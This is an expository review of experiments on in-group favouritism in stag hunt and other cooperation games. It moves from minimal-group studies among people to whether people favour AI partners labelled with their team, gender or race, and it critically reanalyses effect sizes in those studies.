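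This is strong evidence against a pure preference account, at least for groups this minimal. Its implications for a stag hunt are less clear. In a prisoner's dilemma, Ann earns more by defecting even if Bob is certain to cooperate, so a stronger expectation that he will cooperate should not by itself make her cooperate. Yamagishi proposed that people with an in-group partner treat the game as though joint cooperation were the best outcome for each of them, but Jin and Yamagishi assumed this change and did not observe it. Ann might also cooperate when Bob knows her group because she worries about what he will think of her.

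Imada and colleagues measured that worry directly. They told American students that they belonged to two minimal groups, one based on their taste in art and the other on how they estimated numbers of dots. Each student then imagined having 300 cents and decided how much to send to each of four partners, knowing that the experimenter would double whatever was sent and that the partner faced the same choice. The averages below are for the 367 students in the final sample.

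| Groups the partner shared | Cents sent | Cents expected from the partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 209 | 201 |
| Dot estimation only | 181 | 165 |
| Art only | 170 | 153 |
| Neither | 168 | 145 |

Expectations accounted for part of the effect of sharing a group. Worry about the partner's opinion did not, and students who identified more strongly with their groups did not favour fellow members more. The expectation theory therefore did better at explaining why sharing a group mattered, but worse at predicting how the effect would vary with the number of shared groups. Imada and colleagues took the theory to imply that one shared group should be as good as two, but two worked much better than one, and a shared taste in art made no significant difference unless the partner shared the other group as well. The money was hypothetical, and students stated their expectations only after deciding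 what to send.

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined the results of many experiments on cooperation within and between groups. They measured favouritism with d, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation, and found a small to medium effect of 0.32. The effect was 0.19 in situations like the dictator game, where one person divides money and the other has no decision to make, and 0.42 in social dilemmas and other situations where each player's result depends on both players' choices. It was also larger when both players knew that they shared a group.

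Players in a dictator game don't need to predict what the other person will do, so the 0.19 is probably the better measure of how much more people care about a fellow member. Expectations could account for much of the rest of the 0.42. This division is rough because the games differ in other ways too, but it suggests that caring and expectations both contribute, and that caring does not contribute more.

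### A stag hunt with minimal groups

Earlier stag hunt experiments had found in-group favouritism but had not measured what people expected of their partners. Imagawa and colleagues set out to measure these expectations. They recruited 300 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site in November 2025 and kept 287 after exclusions. The participants were 50 years old on average, and about three quarters were men. Each chose between paintings and was then told that their taste placed them in the "Klee group", although the experimenters put everyone in that group.

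The payoffs were those of the example above, in yen: 200 each for joint stag, 100 for hare and nothing for stag alone. Everyone played three rounds in random order, with a partner from the Klee group, one from the Kandinsky group and one whose group they did not know. In the first two cases, the instructions said that the partner knew the participant's group too. In each round, participants made their own choice and predicted whether the partner would choose stag or hare. They got no feedback between rounds. (They believed they were playing live with other people, but the experimenters simulated the matches afterwards to work out the bonuses.)

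| Partner | Chose stag | Expected the partner to choose stag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-group | 78% | 81% |
| Group unknown | 71% | 71% |
| Out-group | 66% | 67% |

Stag choices differed by 12 percentage points between in-group and out-group partners, or about 35 of the 287 people. A standard conversion from odds gives an effect size (d) of about 0.34, which is ordinary for experiments of this kind. The strength of the link between expectations and choices is new. People who expected more cooperation from the in-group partner than from the out-group partner were far more likely to favour the in-group partner in their own choices, with an odds ratio of about 70.

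Imagawa and colleagues also tested whether preferences explained participants' choices. At the end of the study, participants divided money between themselves and each kind of partner. Those who favored the in-group more when dividing money did not favor it more when choosing stag, and expectations still predicted choices after the researchers controlled for generosity.

The odds ratio of 70 is suspiciously large. People who had just chosen hare may have predicted that their partner would too, to make their own choice look sensible. Imagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect because they measured expectations after the choice. Participants also gave a yes-or-no prediction rather than a probability. Because p* is one half in this game, we can tell from the prediction which choice they would expect to earn more, but not how sure they were. Everyone also faced all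 three kinds of partner in a row, which may have led them to think the partner's group was supposed to matter.

The low figure for out-group partners is hard to explain. Bounded generalized reciprocity predicts that people will treat them like partners whose group is unknown. Social identity theory allows for worse treatment, but Imagawa and colleagues argue that this treatment should then not depend on what people expect from the out-group, and in this experiment it did. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found that discrimination generally comes from treating the in-group better rather than treating the out-group worse. Imagawa and colleagues suggest that the drop may be due to chance. Because similar drops are so rare in other studies, that is a reasonable guess until someone repeats the experiment.

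### Nationality, culture and caste

Real groups differ from minimal ones because people already have opinions about them. Ali Ahmed's *Group Identity, Social Distance and Intergroup Bias* (2007) is one of three earlier studies that Imagawa and colleagues cite for favouritism in stag hunts. The other two grouped people by nationality and culture.

*An Experimental Study on the Relevance and Scope of Nationality* (Stoddard and Leibbrandt, 2014) varied how much players from Japan, Korea and China knew about their partners. Players were more likely to aim for the payoff-dominant equilibrium with a partner of their own nationality when nationality was all they knew about the partner. The effect shrank when they knew something else too, and its strength depended on the nationality. An earlier version, *An Experimental Study on the Relevance and Scope of Culture*, found no effect once players had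 other information. This is easier to explain if the label works through expectations, because players with better evidence about a partner need the label less. Players also treated a partner of a different nationality about the same as one whose nationality they did not know, so they did not cooperate less with a partner because they knew the partner was out-group.

In Peryman and Kelsey's *Ambiguity when Playing Coordination Games Across Cultures* (2021), British and East Asian students at the University of Exeter could see from their opponent's appearance whether they shared a culture. The British students chose the safer option more often against an East Asian opponent, while the East Asian students showed no significant difference. Peryman and Kelsey found that the British students acted as though East Asians would be more cautious than other British people, and concluded that this stereotype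 was misleading. If they are right, the British students were responding at least partly to a mistaken belief about East Asians, and might have chosen stag more often with a different out-group.

Being in the same group doesn't always help players coordinate. Imagawa and colleagues note one exception to the usual pattern, a study of high- and low-caste men in Indian villages by Brooks, Hoff and Pandey (2018). According to Ideas for India, a policy website, each man played five rounds of a stag hunt with an anonymous man of the same caste status and five with a man of a different one. High-caste men coordinated far less efficiently than low-caste men. The researchers' explanation is that a high-caste man who chose stag alone could take his partner's choice of hare as an insult and retaliate in later rounds. Groups can have their own norms for responding to a failed hunt, and over several rounds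 these may matter more than players' initial trust.

Reminding people of their group can also reduce cooperation if the group divides them from their partners. *Which Hat to Wear?* (2014) used minimum-effort games, which resemble stag hunts with many levels of effort. Participants reminded of their ethnic identity were significantly less likely to choose high effort.

### How much of a group does it take?

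The minimum-effort game also provides the best evidence on whether a group label alone is enough. In *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (Chen and Chen, 2011), two players each choose an effort level between 110 and 170. Each earns the lower of the two efforts, minus 0.75 times their own effort. If they can choose only 110 or 170, the game is a stag hunt in which joint high effort pays 42.5, low effort pays 27.5 whatever the partner does, and high effort alone loses 17.5. The threshold is 0.75, so high effort has the higher expected payoff only if the partner's probability of choosing it is above 75%.

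Chen and Chen modelled the preference route by having a player give a weight of α to the partner's payoff and 1 − α to his or her own. With two effort levels, the threshold becomes 0.75(1 − α), which is below one half when α is more than one third. They got the same figure for α with a different method that covers all the effort levels. As players learn, they should drift towards the lowest effort if α is below one third and towards the highest if it is above.

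The experiment tested this with 216 people, nearly all of them University of Michigan students, who played 50 rounds with changing partners. Some joined a red or green group by picking an envelope at random. Others did this and then spent up to ten minutes in an online chat with their group, working out which of two artists had painted two pictures. Control participants had no groups.

With the envelope alone, average effort was about 9 units higher with in-group partners and 11 units higher with out-group partners than in the control sessions, but neither difference was significant. After the chat, effort with in-group partners was 24 units higher than in the control sessions, while effort with out-group partners was almost unchanged. In all three sessions that matched people with members of their chat group, effort moved towards the highest level.

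Chen and Chen attribute this to stronger concern for the partner. But a ten-minute chat could just as easily convince people that their group-mates are sensible and will aim for the higher payoff, and effort choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations. In-group players also met the same five people repeatedly, while control players met eleven, and a smaller group may settle on a good convention more easily. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the in-group players who never chatted also met only five people.

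It is unclear why a painter's name had an effect in Japan when a coloured card did so little in Michigan. The Japanese participants thought they shared a taste with their group. They also compared all three kinds of partner directly, whereas Chen and Chen gave each person only one kind to avoid hinting at the study's purpose. The Michigan experiment also had only three sessions of each type, too few to rule out a modest effect.

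Feeling close to a partner might also help by prompting people to ask "what should we do?", as team reasoners do. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, looked for this effect in games where two people try to pick the same card without communicating. Suppose three cards are worth 10 points, one is worth 9, and the players can't tell the 10s apart. Two people who each pick a 10 match only a third of the time, so they average 3.3 points. A team reasoner sees that both should pick the 9, because then they always match and score 9.

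In an online experiment with 632 people, Thom and colleagues tried to create a sense of "we" by matching partners on nationality and politics, giving them a joint lottery and having them count words like "our". These steps did not make people feel significantly closer or change their choices. People who felt closer to their partner made slightly more of the choices a team reasoner would make, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3% of the variation in those choices.

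A second experiment paired people with either a friend or a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other but did not make significantly more team-reasoning choices, averaging 10.0 out of 20 against 9.6 for strangers. Strangers who felt closer to each other made more team-reasoning choices, but this was not true of friends, who seem to have relied on what they knew about each other to guess what the other would pick. These games have no safe option like the hare, so they test whether closeness helps people find the same answer, not whether it makes them accept the risk of choosing stag alone.

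### When an out-group partner makes the stag more attractive

One explanation based on expectations is that people expect more cooperation from their own group. Le Coq, Tremewan and Wagner (2015), in *On the effects of group identity in strategic environments*, propose a different one, in which a group label affects how predictable the partner seems. They argue that people are more likely to act as if a partner were choosing at random when that partner is from the out-group.

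If people assume that an outsider is equally likely to choose stag or hare, which is the assumption behind risk dominance in a game with two choices, they can end up choosing stag either more or less often with their own group. Suppose Ann puts the chance that a fellow member will choose stag at 0.7 and the chance that an outsider will at 0.5. If p*, the chance above which stag is the better choice, is 0.6, she should choose stag with the fellow member and hare with the outsider. But if she puts the fellow member's chance at 0.3 and p* is 0.4, she should choose hare with the fellow member and stag with the outsider.

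Le Coq and colleagues tested this on 120 students in Vienna, using minimal groups whose members could chat. Besides the stag and the hare, their games had a third option with a medium payoff and some protection if the partner chose differently. The best reply to a partner choosing at random was the hare in two games, the middle option in one and the stag in two. In the first game each student played, 56% of those with an out-group partner chose this best reply, compared with 41% of those with an in-group partner.

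Across the five games, the share of people choosing stag varied much less with an in-group partner (46% to 58%) than with an out-group partner (17% to 79%). In one of the games where stag was the best reply to a random partner, 79% chose it with an out-group partner and only 54% with an in-group partner. The exact figures mean little, because each percentage comes from a group of 6 to 19 people and the results of one game clearly contradicted the theory. The overall difference was only just significant on a one-sided test.

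People's stated beliefs only partly fit the theory. These beliefs accounted for the whole difference between choices made with in-group partners and choices made with out-group partners, but people with out-group partners did not report beliefs closer to 50-50 than people with in-group partners did.

Le Coq and colleagues first noticed the pattern in a different game, in which two players take turns either stopping or letting a pot grow. People kept going longer with out-group partners than with in-group partners, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and earned 58 points on average compared with 35. The pot grew so quickly that a selfish player should have stopped only if the partner was more than 6/7 likely to stop at the next turn, and a player who could not predict an outsider had little reason to be that sure.

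## Do people treat an AI as a member of a group?

People treat an AI as a member of their group under some conditions. They have given more to machines whose faces matched their own ethnicity, and they have assigned louder noise to human opponents than to robot teammates. The evidence is stronger when the person and the machine share a result, as teammates do, than when they share only a group label, which is all that an experimenter would add to a stag hunt.

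### Computers as social actors

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began repeating experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. The results were often similar. Nass, Steuer, Tauber and colleagues (1993) found in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* that even people who knew computers well trusted one computer's praise of another more than a computer's praise of itself.

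Nass and his colleagues summed up their thesis as "computers are social actors" (CASA), though they did not think people believed computers had feelings. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people unthinkingly apply social rules to computers, including politeness, gender stereotypes and a sense of shared ethnicity. Byron Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation in *The Media Equation* (1996). Until recently only living things behaved socially, so people evolved to react to social cues automatically, and still do when the cues come from a machine.

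If this is right, a group label could lead people to treat an AI partner as a group member even if nobody believes it is one. The label should also have this effect on everyone, however much they know about computers.

The best-known CASA experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to judge an interviewer's work more kindly when the interviewer, rather than someone else, asks them about it. In the experiment, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and displayed messages praising its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if students were being polite to the first computer. Only 20 students took part in these two conditions.

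In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) followed the original scripts with 132 people and found an average rating of 5.7 in both conditions. The original study had found a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a social effect. The replication included enough people that its result makes a true difference of more than about 0.4 standard deviations unlikely.

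Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a machine only while it is new to them, and in 1994 few had seen a computer do anything sociable. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* fits this idea, since adults under 30 no longer showed the effect but those aged 43 to 51 did. However, the original estimate came from 20 people and could have been far too high. Heyselaar also suggests that today's participants may assume any two computers are connected, and so may have been polite to both.

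People don't automatically treat robots like humans either, even though robots are newer than desktop computers. *One size fits all?* (2026) measured whether people are considerate enough to leave others a choice, and participants did not show robots the consideration that people show humans. Many of the older experiments couldn't make this comparison because, as Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) pointed out, they had no human control group.

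So it is doubtful that everyone responds socially to every computer. But the desktop computer in the politeness experiment never called itself "I", and an AI that holds a conversation gives far more social cues. People could also see some machines as in-group or out-group members without doing so automatically. To test this, experimenters have to assign the machine to a group.

### What makes an AI "in-group"?

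An experimenter can give an AI a nationality, race, gender or other category that the participant shares. The experimenter can also put the AI on the participant's team, usually with a shared result. A third method is to say that the AI resembles or represents the participant's group, for example because it learned from people in that group or acts on their behalf.

These methods would affect a stag hunt in different ways. A shared category doesn't change the payoffs, so like any group label, it can only affect people's choices by changing what they expect their partner to do or how much they care about their partner.

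Sharing a result changes the payoffs. If the two players in the high-hare game pool their points and split them equally, p* falls from 0.625 to 0.25, just as it does for a player who values both players' points equally. With pooling, even a selfish player with no attachment to the partner would choose stag more readily.

Telling people that an AI learned from their group gives them evidence about what it will do. Someone who expects compatriots to choose stag has reason to expect the same of an AI trained on those compatriots' choices. Research on AI teammates described by race has used this kind of description, but the experiments below mostly used shared teams and categories.

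### Teammates

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested the effect of sharing a team name separately from the effect of sharing an evaluation. They asked 56 students to rank 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer whose ranking differed from the student's by a fixed rule, and could afterwards change their own ranking. Half the students were told that they and the "blue computer" made up the "blue team", and the other half that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Within each half, some students were also told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer.

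Sharing an evaluation affected everything the researchers measured. Students felt more like part of a team, saw the computer as more similar to themselves, thought its information was better and moved their rankings closer to its own. According to a calculation from the published statistics, the shared evaluation accounted for about 17% of the variation in how far they moved, excluding variation due to other factors. The team name had no detectable effect on any measure, including the most basic one, whether students felt they were on a team.

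Nass and colleagues' sample was too small to reliably detect a typical effect of the name, although they argued otherwise. With 28 students on each side of the comparison, they had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.32 standard deviations, the average that Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found for groups of people. The Nass experiment shows that a shared result matters much more than a colour, but the colour could still have had an effect of that size. Some later accounts nonetheless describe labels as effective. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* (2017) lists greater cooperation with a computer of one's own team colour as an established example of CASA, and *Talking body* (2024) reports that people saw a computer more positively if it was labelled as a teammate.

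People can feel strong loyalty to a machine when they share more with it than a team name. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) put 81 students into teams of two people and two robots, all wearing armbands in the team's colour. Two teams competed to guess prices, and each team's answer was the average of its members' guesses. After each round, a member of the winning team chose a noise level for each of the eight players, on a scale that supposedly went up to 135 decibels. The students believed the noise was as unpleasant for the robots as for the people.

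Participants chose softer noise for robots on their own team than for humans on the other team. Leaving aside other sources of variation, group membership accounted for 59% of the variation in noise levels, compared with 18% for whether a player was human or robot. This happened both with humanoid robots that greeted people in English and with robots that had the body of a robot vacuum cleaner and only beeped.

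Fraune also checked whether students saw the robots as members of their group. On a seven-point scale, students rated the feeling of being a group at an average of 5.4 with human teammates, 4.5 with robot teammates and 3.7 with human opponents. They liked their robot teammates no more than their human opponents, so they seem to have spared the robots because the robots were on their team.

This is the best evidence that people can place a machine inside their group and some humans outside it. But students had to give each player a different level of noise, so even a student with only a slight preference had to favour someone. The armbands also came with a shared result, a rival team and a rigged game in which opponents chose louder noise than teammates did, so the experiment doesn't show how much the armbands would have done alone. Students also didn't have to predict what a robot would choose,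 which they would have to do in a stag hunt.

de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, measured cooperation more directly. They gave each of 116 students 30 lottery tickets to divide between a private account, an account shared with two teammates and an account shared with all six players. The experimenters multiplied the tickets in the team account by 2.5 and those in the six-player account by 4, then split each account equally among the people or machines that shared it. They told students which of the other players were human and which were machines.

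| Teammates | Players on the other team | Share put in the team account minus share put in the six-player account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | 12.6 points |
| Machine | Machine | 14.3 points |
| Human | Machine | 7.8 points |
| Machine | Human | 0.7 points |

Students favoured their team in every case except when their teammates were machines and the outsiders were human. de Melo and colleagues concluded that the effects of sharing a team with the machines and being human like the outsiders had cancelled out. But if the two effects added up, the preference should have been largest with human teammates and machine outsiders, and it was smaller there than when the other players were all human or all machines. Favouritism was also not the only reason to prefer the team, because each ticket a student put in the team account returned 0.83 tickets to that student, compared with 0.67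 from the six-player account.

In a follow-up with 47 people, the teammates were always machines with faces of the participant's own ethnicity. Participants favoured this team when the human outsiders had faces of a different ethnicity, but not when the outsiders' faces matched the participant's ethnicity. This suggests that people can favour a machine over a human if they have enough in common with the machine, although the result comes from 24 people and was barely significant (p = 0.044).

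### Shared categories

In another experiment, de Melo and colleagues varied only the partner's face and whether the partner was supposedly a human or a machine. They gave 184 business students 20 lottery tickets each and let them give some to the partner, who had no decision to make. Students gave away 23% of their tickets when the face matched their own ethnicity and 13% when it did not. The matching face had about the same effect for machine and human partners.

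The difference is about 0.57 standard deviations, three times the average of 0.19 that Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found for dictator games between people. Expected cooperation cannot explain it, because the partner in a dictator game makes no decision. Caring about the partner is also a strange explanation when the partner is a machine. In an earlier experiment with the same game, the researchers said that nobody would get the prize if a machine won the lottery. If students in this experiment heard the same, their gifts to a machine helped no one, which looks more like the unreflective habit that Nass and Moon described. The researchers do not report asking students whether they thought of a machine as having an ethnicity.

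de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, tested 945 people in the United States and Japan in a prisoner's dilemma that lasted 20 rounds. Each partner had a face typical of one of the two countries. When the face came from the other culture, people cooperated with supposed humans in 41% of rounds and with machines in 34%. When it came from their own culture, there was no significant difference between humans and machines. de Melo and Terada concluded that a shared culture can offset people's bias against machines.

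The averages look less encouraging. With partners of the same culture, people cooperated about 37% of the time, at almost the same rate with humans as with machines. Compared with partners from the other culture, cooperation was about 3 percentage points higher with machines and about 4 points lower with humans. The gap between humans and machines therefore closed at least as much because people cooperated less with humans of their own culture as because they cooperated more with machines. The 3-point increase for machines could easily be due to chance.

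de Melo and Terada did check the faces with a separate group of people, who sometimes found them ambiguous. Japanese people identified the white face as American more easily than Americans did, which is unsurprising in a country with many ethnic groups. For some American participants, the "same culture" face may not have signalled much about culture.

A robot's origin can also influence people when it is conveyed by a description rather than a face. *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent in a Robot's Ethnic Identity* (2024) cites a finding by Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt that changing where a robot supposedly came from affected how people classified it and how human it seemed to them. This finding concerns impressions, and people can rate a robot favorably without risking anything on it.

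In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver chooses how much to return. *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents* (Sun, Xu and Xu, 2024) reports two pre-registered studies using this game, one in a Chinese laboratory and one online in the United States, with 160 people in each. Participants trusted in-group AIs significantly more than out-group AIs, and humanlike AIs more than others. In the American study, the effect seemed to work partly through an emotional connection with the AI. The trust game is closer to a stag hunt than a gift of lottery tickets is, because the sender takes a risk and gains only if the AI returns enough. But researchers cannot tell from the amount sent whether the in-group label changed trust or generosity.

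People can also respond less favourably to a machine because it shares a category with them. In *The black sheep effect* (2019), participants met one robot linked to their own field, psychology, and another linked to engineering. When the psychology robot was incompetent, they stood about 17 centimetres closer to the engineering robot. Psychologists call it the black sheep effect when people judge a poor member of their own group more harshly than an outsider.

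### Favouring one's own group or a popular one

An experiment needs participants from both groups to distinguish in-group favouritism from a general preference for one kind of AI. If women cooperate more with a female AI than with a male AI, they may be favouring their own gender, but if men also cooperate more with the female AI, at least part of the preference has nothing to do with belonging to a group.

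In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 223 women and 179 men in the United Kingdom play one-round prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. The instructions described each partner as a human or a bot, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. Participants chose whether to cooperate and predicted what the partner would do. The table shows how often they cooperated with male and female partners.

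| Participants | Female human | Male human | Female AI | Male AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 69% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| Men | 54% | 40% | 48% | 36% |

Women and men both preferred female partners, which mostly explains how their responses varied with the AI's gender. An experiment with only women would have found a 17-point preference for AI of their own gender, while one with only men would have found a 12-point preference for AI of the other gender.

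If a female label adds a points to everyone's cooperation and a shared gender adds b, women favour female AI by a + b, and men favour it by a − b because the male AI shares their gender. For AI partners, the gaps are 17 and 12 points, so a is 14.5 and b is 2.5. For human partners, the gaps are 31 and 14 points, so a is 22.5 and b is 8.5. Gender stereotypes therefore carried over to AI fairly well, but favouritism towards one's own gender mostly did not.

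Bazazi and colleagues found that women favoured female humans more than the general preference for female partners would predict. They found no significant effect of this kind with AI, although their 2024 preprint, which used a different test, had reported a weak one for women with female AI (p = 0.04).

People's predictions help explain the popularity of female partners. Among participants who defected against a male partner, 82% expected him to defect too, compared with 51% of those who defected against a female partner. The gender labels clearly mattered to participants, although the quiz before the game tested whether they understood the payoffs, not whether they believed a bot could have a gender. The instructions may also have made gender look like evidence of how a bot would behave, because they described the bots as having learned by watching humans and playing each other, and then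 having picked a gender based on that experience.

People did not always cooperate when they expected their partner to. Nearly half of those who defected against a female partner expected her to cooperate, and this was especially common with female AI partners. In a stag hunt, where players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner, the same expectations should produce more cooperation.

The lottery-ticket experiment with faces has the same problem. About 56% of the students described themselves as Southeast Asian, and Southeast Asian faces appeared about five times as often among the faces that matched a student's ethnicity as among those that didn't. If all the students had been more generous to Southeast Asian faces, the result would have looked like favouritism towards their own ethnicity. De Melo and Terada's design is less vulnerable to this problem because both Americans and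 Japanese people met both kinds of face.

Minimal groups with randomly assigned members avoid the problem because neither group has a reputation. In *When a Robot's Group Membership Matters* (2013), Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues placed people and a humanoid robot in minimal groups, and people rated the in-group robot more favourably and saw it as more human. This suggests that even a meaningless group label can change how people see a machine, but the main evidence is again ratings. *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, a study registered in January 2026, goes beyond ratings by asking participants to act as employers and divide tasks between human workers and generative AI. It uses both political parties and minimal groups, so it could show whether a preference for an in-group AI depends on what people already think of the group.

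## Experiments in which the AI teammate was described by race

Two experiments have used a variant of the stag hunt to test whether a racial label on an AI teammate changes how people work with it. In the first, Black and White participants each scored higher with an AI supposedly trained on people of their own race than with one supposedly trained on people of the other race, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The second, five times as large, found that the label's effect varied with the participant's race, though not in the way in-group favouritism predicts. Both relied mainly on game scores, which reflect skill as well as willingness to cooperate.

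### The Pig Chase game

The game, Pig Chase, comes from a 2017 contest for AI programs that had to work with an unfamiliar partner. Microsoft's *Presenting the winners of the Project Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge* describes the game as an extension of the stag hunt. Two players chase a pig around a small grid and catch it by surrounding it so it has no free square left. Either player can instead leave through an exit.

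The version used in the race experiments has a board of 9 × 9 squares, but the players can move only within a 5 × 5 area. The participant starts in the upper right corner, the AI in the lower left and the pig in the middle. Catching the pig, the equivalent of hunting the stag, earns the participant 25 points, and leaving, the equivalent of hunting the hare, earns 5. Every action subtracts 1 point, including turning to face another way, and a trial lasts at most 25 actions. Participants played 15 trials, the first three for practice.

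In an ordinary stag hunt, each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. In Pig Chase, a participant can start chasing, watch where the AI goes, and leave if the chase is going badly.

Players in the contest version had good reason to watch their partner, because it moved at random in a quarter of the games and chased the pig in the rest, according to *HogRider* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2018). In the race experiments, the partner was a simple program that always chased the pig, using A*, a standard path-finding method, to take the shortest route.

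The instructions told some participants that this program had learned from Black people, some that it had learned from White people, and some that it had learned from people, with no mention of race. In fact, the program had not learned from anyone and was the same in every condition, so differences between conditions must come from the description or from chance. Participants could also take the description as evidence of how the AI would play.

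### The first study

For *Examining the Effects of Race on Human-AI Cooperation* (2021), Atkins, Brown and Dancy recruited 186 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Half were Black and half White, so about 31 of each race read each description. The table shows their average final scores.

| Participants | Black-labelled AI | White-labelled AI | No racial label |
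| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 22.6 | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| White | 24.1 | 39.1 | 62.6 |

Black participants scored 10.3 points more with the Black-labelled AI than with the White-labelled one, and White participants scored 15.0 points more with the White-labelled AI. The calculation used above for gender labels gives an advantage of about 2 points for the White label in general and about 13 for a matching label, so a shared race seems to matter much more than the White label itself.

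These averages are very imprecise, however. White participants scored significantly higher than Black participants overall (p < .05), but neither the label (p = .64) nor the interaction between label and participant's race (p = .17) had a significant effect. The published statistics imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 77 points. The 13-point advantage for a matching label is therefore about 0.16 standard deviations, half the average that Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found for cooperation between people. The advantage is also slightly smaller than its standard error, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a true effect as large as that average.

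White participants did best with the unlabelled AI, by 23.5 points over the White-labelled AI, which is also hard to explain. Atkins and colleagues suggest that people assume an AI is White unless told otherwise. That could explain why White participants did better with the unlabelled AI than with the Black-labelled one, but not why they did so much better with it than with the White-labelled one. Any mention of race may have distracted people or made them uneasy, or the gap may be noise.

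The survey after the game provides better evidence for in-group favouritism. Participants described the AI's strategy in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. With the Black-labelled AI, 15 Black participants and 4 White participants described it as cooperating with them. With the White-labelled AI, 10 Black participants and 11 White participants did. White participants were also more likely to describe the Black-labelled AI as unintelligent or as having no pattern (12 people) than the White-labelled one (4 people).

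If each cell had 31 people, a rough calculation from the cooperation counts suggests that the two groups would differ this much in their response to the labels by chance only about 2% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because it applies to one of several categories and I would expect at least one to stand out anyway.

 

Atkins's *Catch the Pig! Understanding Interaction Between People and AI* reports that, in the early results, participants overall were most likely to think the unlabelled AI was working with them, followed by the White-labelled AI and then the Black-labelled one. The final counts have the same order (25, 21 and 19 people), but the differences are small.

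### A larger study with photographs

Dulam and Dancy (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people and analysed data from 935 of them after removing incomplete records, repeat attempts and four extreme scores. The 935 included 314 Black participants, 327 White participants and 294 who identified as Asian, mixed or other, whom they grouped as "Non-White".

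The researchers also tried to make the racial labels more noticeable by adding photographs. Two of the seven conditions showed a photograph of a Black person with the description, and two showed a photograph of a White person. The other three used a Black label without a photograph, a White label without a photograph, and no racial label. Each photograph showed a different person, so the design can't fully separate the effect of race from the effect of a particular face.

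This time the combination of label and participant's race had a significant effect on scores (F = 2.22, p < .01), as did the participant's race alone (p < .001). The label alone had no significant effect (p = .12). Participants of different races responded to the labels differently, but no label clearly raised or lowered scores overall.

The effect was small. The combination accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores, leaving aside variation due to the other factors, and chance would produce about 1.3% with this many conditions. The test also doesn't show that people did better with a matching label. Any sufficiently uneven pattern across the 21 cells, even a single photograph putting off a single group, would produce a significant result.

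The pattern Dulam and Dancy describe gives little support to in-group favouritism. Black and "Non-White" participants both had lower scores in two of the three conditions with a Black-labelled AI. Black participants also scored notably low with the unlabelled AI, as they had in the first study. White participants scored well in every condition.

The survey answers are harder to summarise. Two researchers sorted them into seven categories and agreed well (a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). Dulam and Dancy conclude that all three groups viewed the White-labelled AI most favourably, but their own detailed results are less uniform:

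| Participants | When they most often saw the AI as cooperating | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | With either racial label | Least likely of the three groups to call the AI unintelligent |
| White | With the Black label, by a small margin | More likely to call the AI unintelligent with the Black label or no label |
| "Non-White" | Least often with the Black label | More likely to call the AI unintelligent with the Black label or no label |

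Only the "Non-White" group clearly preferred the White-labelled AI on both measures. White participants were slightly more likely to see the Black-labelled AI as cooperative than the White-labelled one, whereas in the first study they had been much less likely to. The first study's strongest evidence for in-group favouritism therefore did not reappear in a sample five times as large.

Participants also rated the AI's intelligence from 0 to 100. Black participants rated it highly whatever they scored. White participants' ratings rose with their scores when the AI had a Black label and a photograph, with a correlation above 0.5 for one photograph and above 0.3 for the other. This could mean that White participants gave a Black-labelled AI credit only when the game went well. But "Non-White" participants showed similar correlations with both White-labelled and Black-labelled AIs, and a few correlations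 of this size among 21 cells are weak evidence for any particular explanation.

### In-group favouritism or racial hierarchy?

The "Non-White" participants help separate in-group favouritism from a general preference for one label. No condition described an AI trained on Asian people or people of mixed race, so neither label clearly matched this group. Their preference for the White-labelled AI must therefore have a source other than in-group favouritism, although some participants of mixed race may have felt that one of the labels partly fitted them.

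Atkins and colleagues, like Dulam and Dancy, look to racial hierarchy to explain why an AI's racial label might affect what participants expect of it. On this account, people absorb a ranking of racial groups from their society and apply it to machines. If the ranking associates intelligence with White people, participants will expect a White-labelled AI to play better, whatever their own race.

Both papers draw on *The Whiteness of AI*, in which Cave and Dihal argue that English-speaking Western culture mostly portrays AI as White. Their examples include humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images and film characters such as the Terminator. They argue that this is because people imagine AI as intelligent, professional and powerful, qualities that racial stereotypes have long reserved for White people. White designers may also make machines in their own image without thinking about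 it, but Cave and Dihal consider this explanation insufficient because the same film and fiction industries have often portrayed aliens as non-White.

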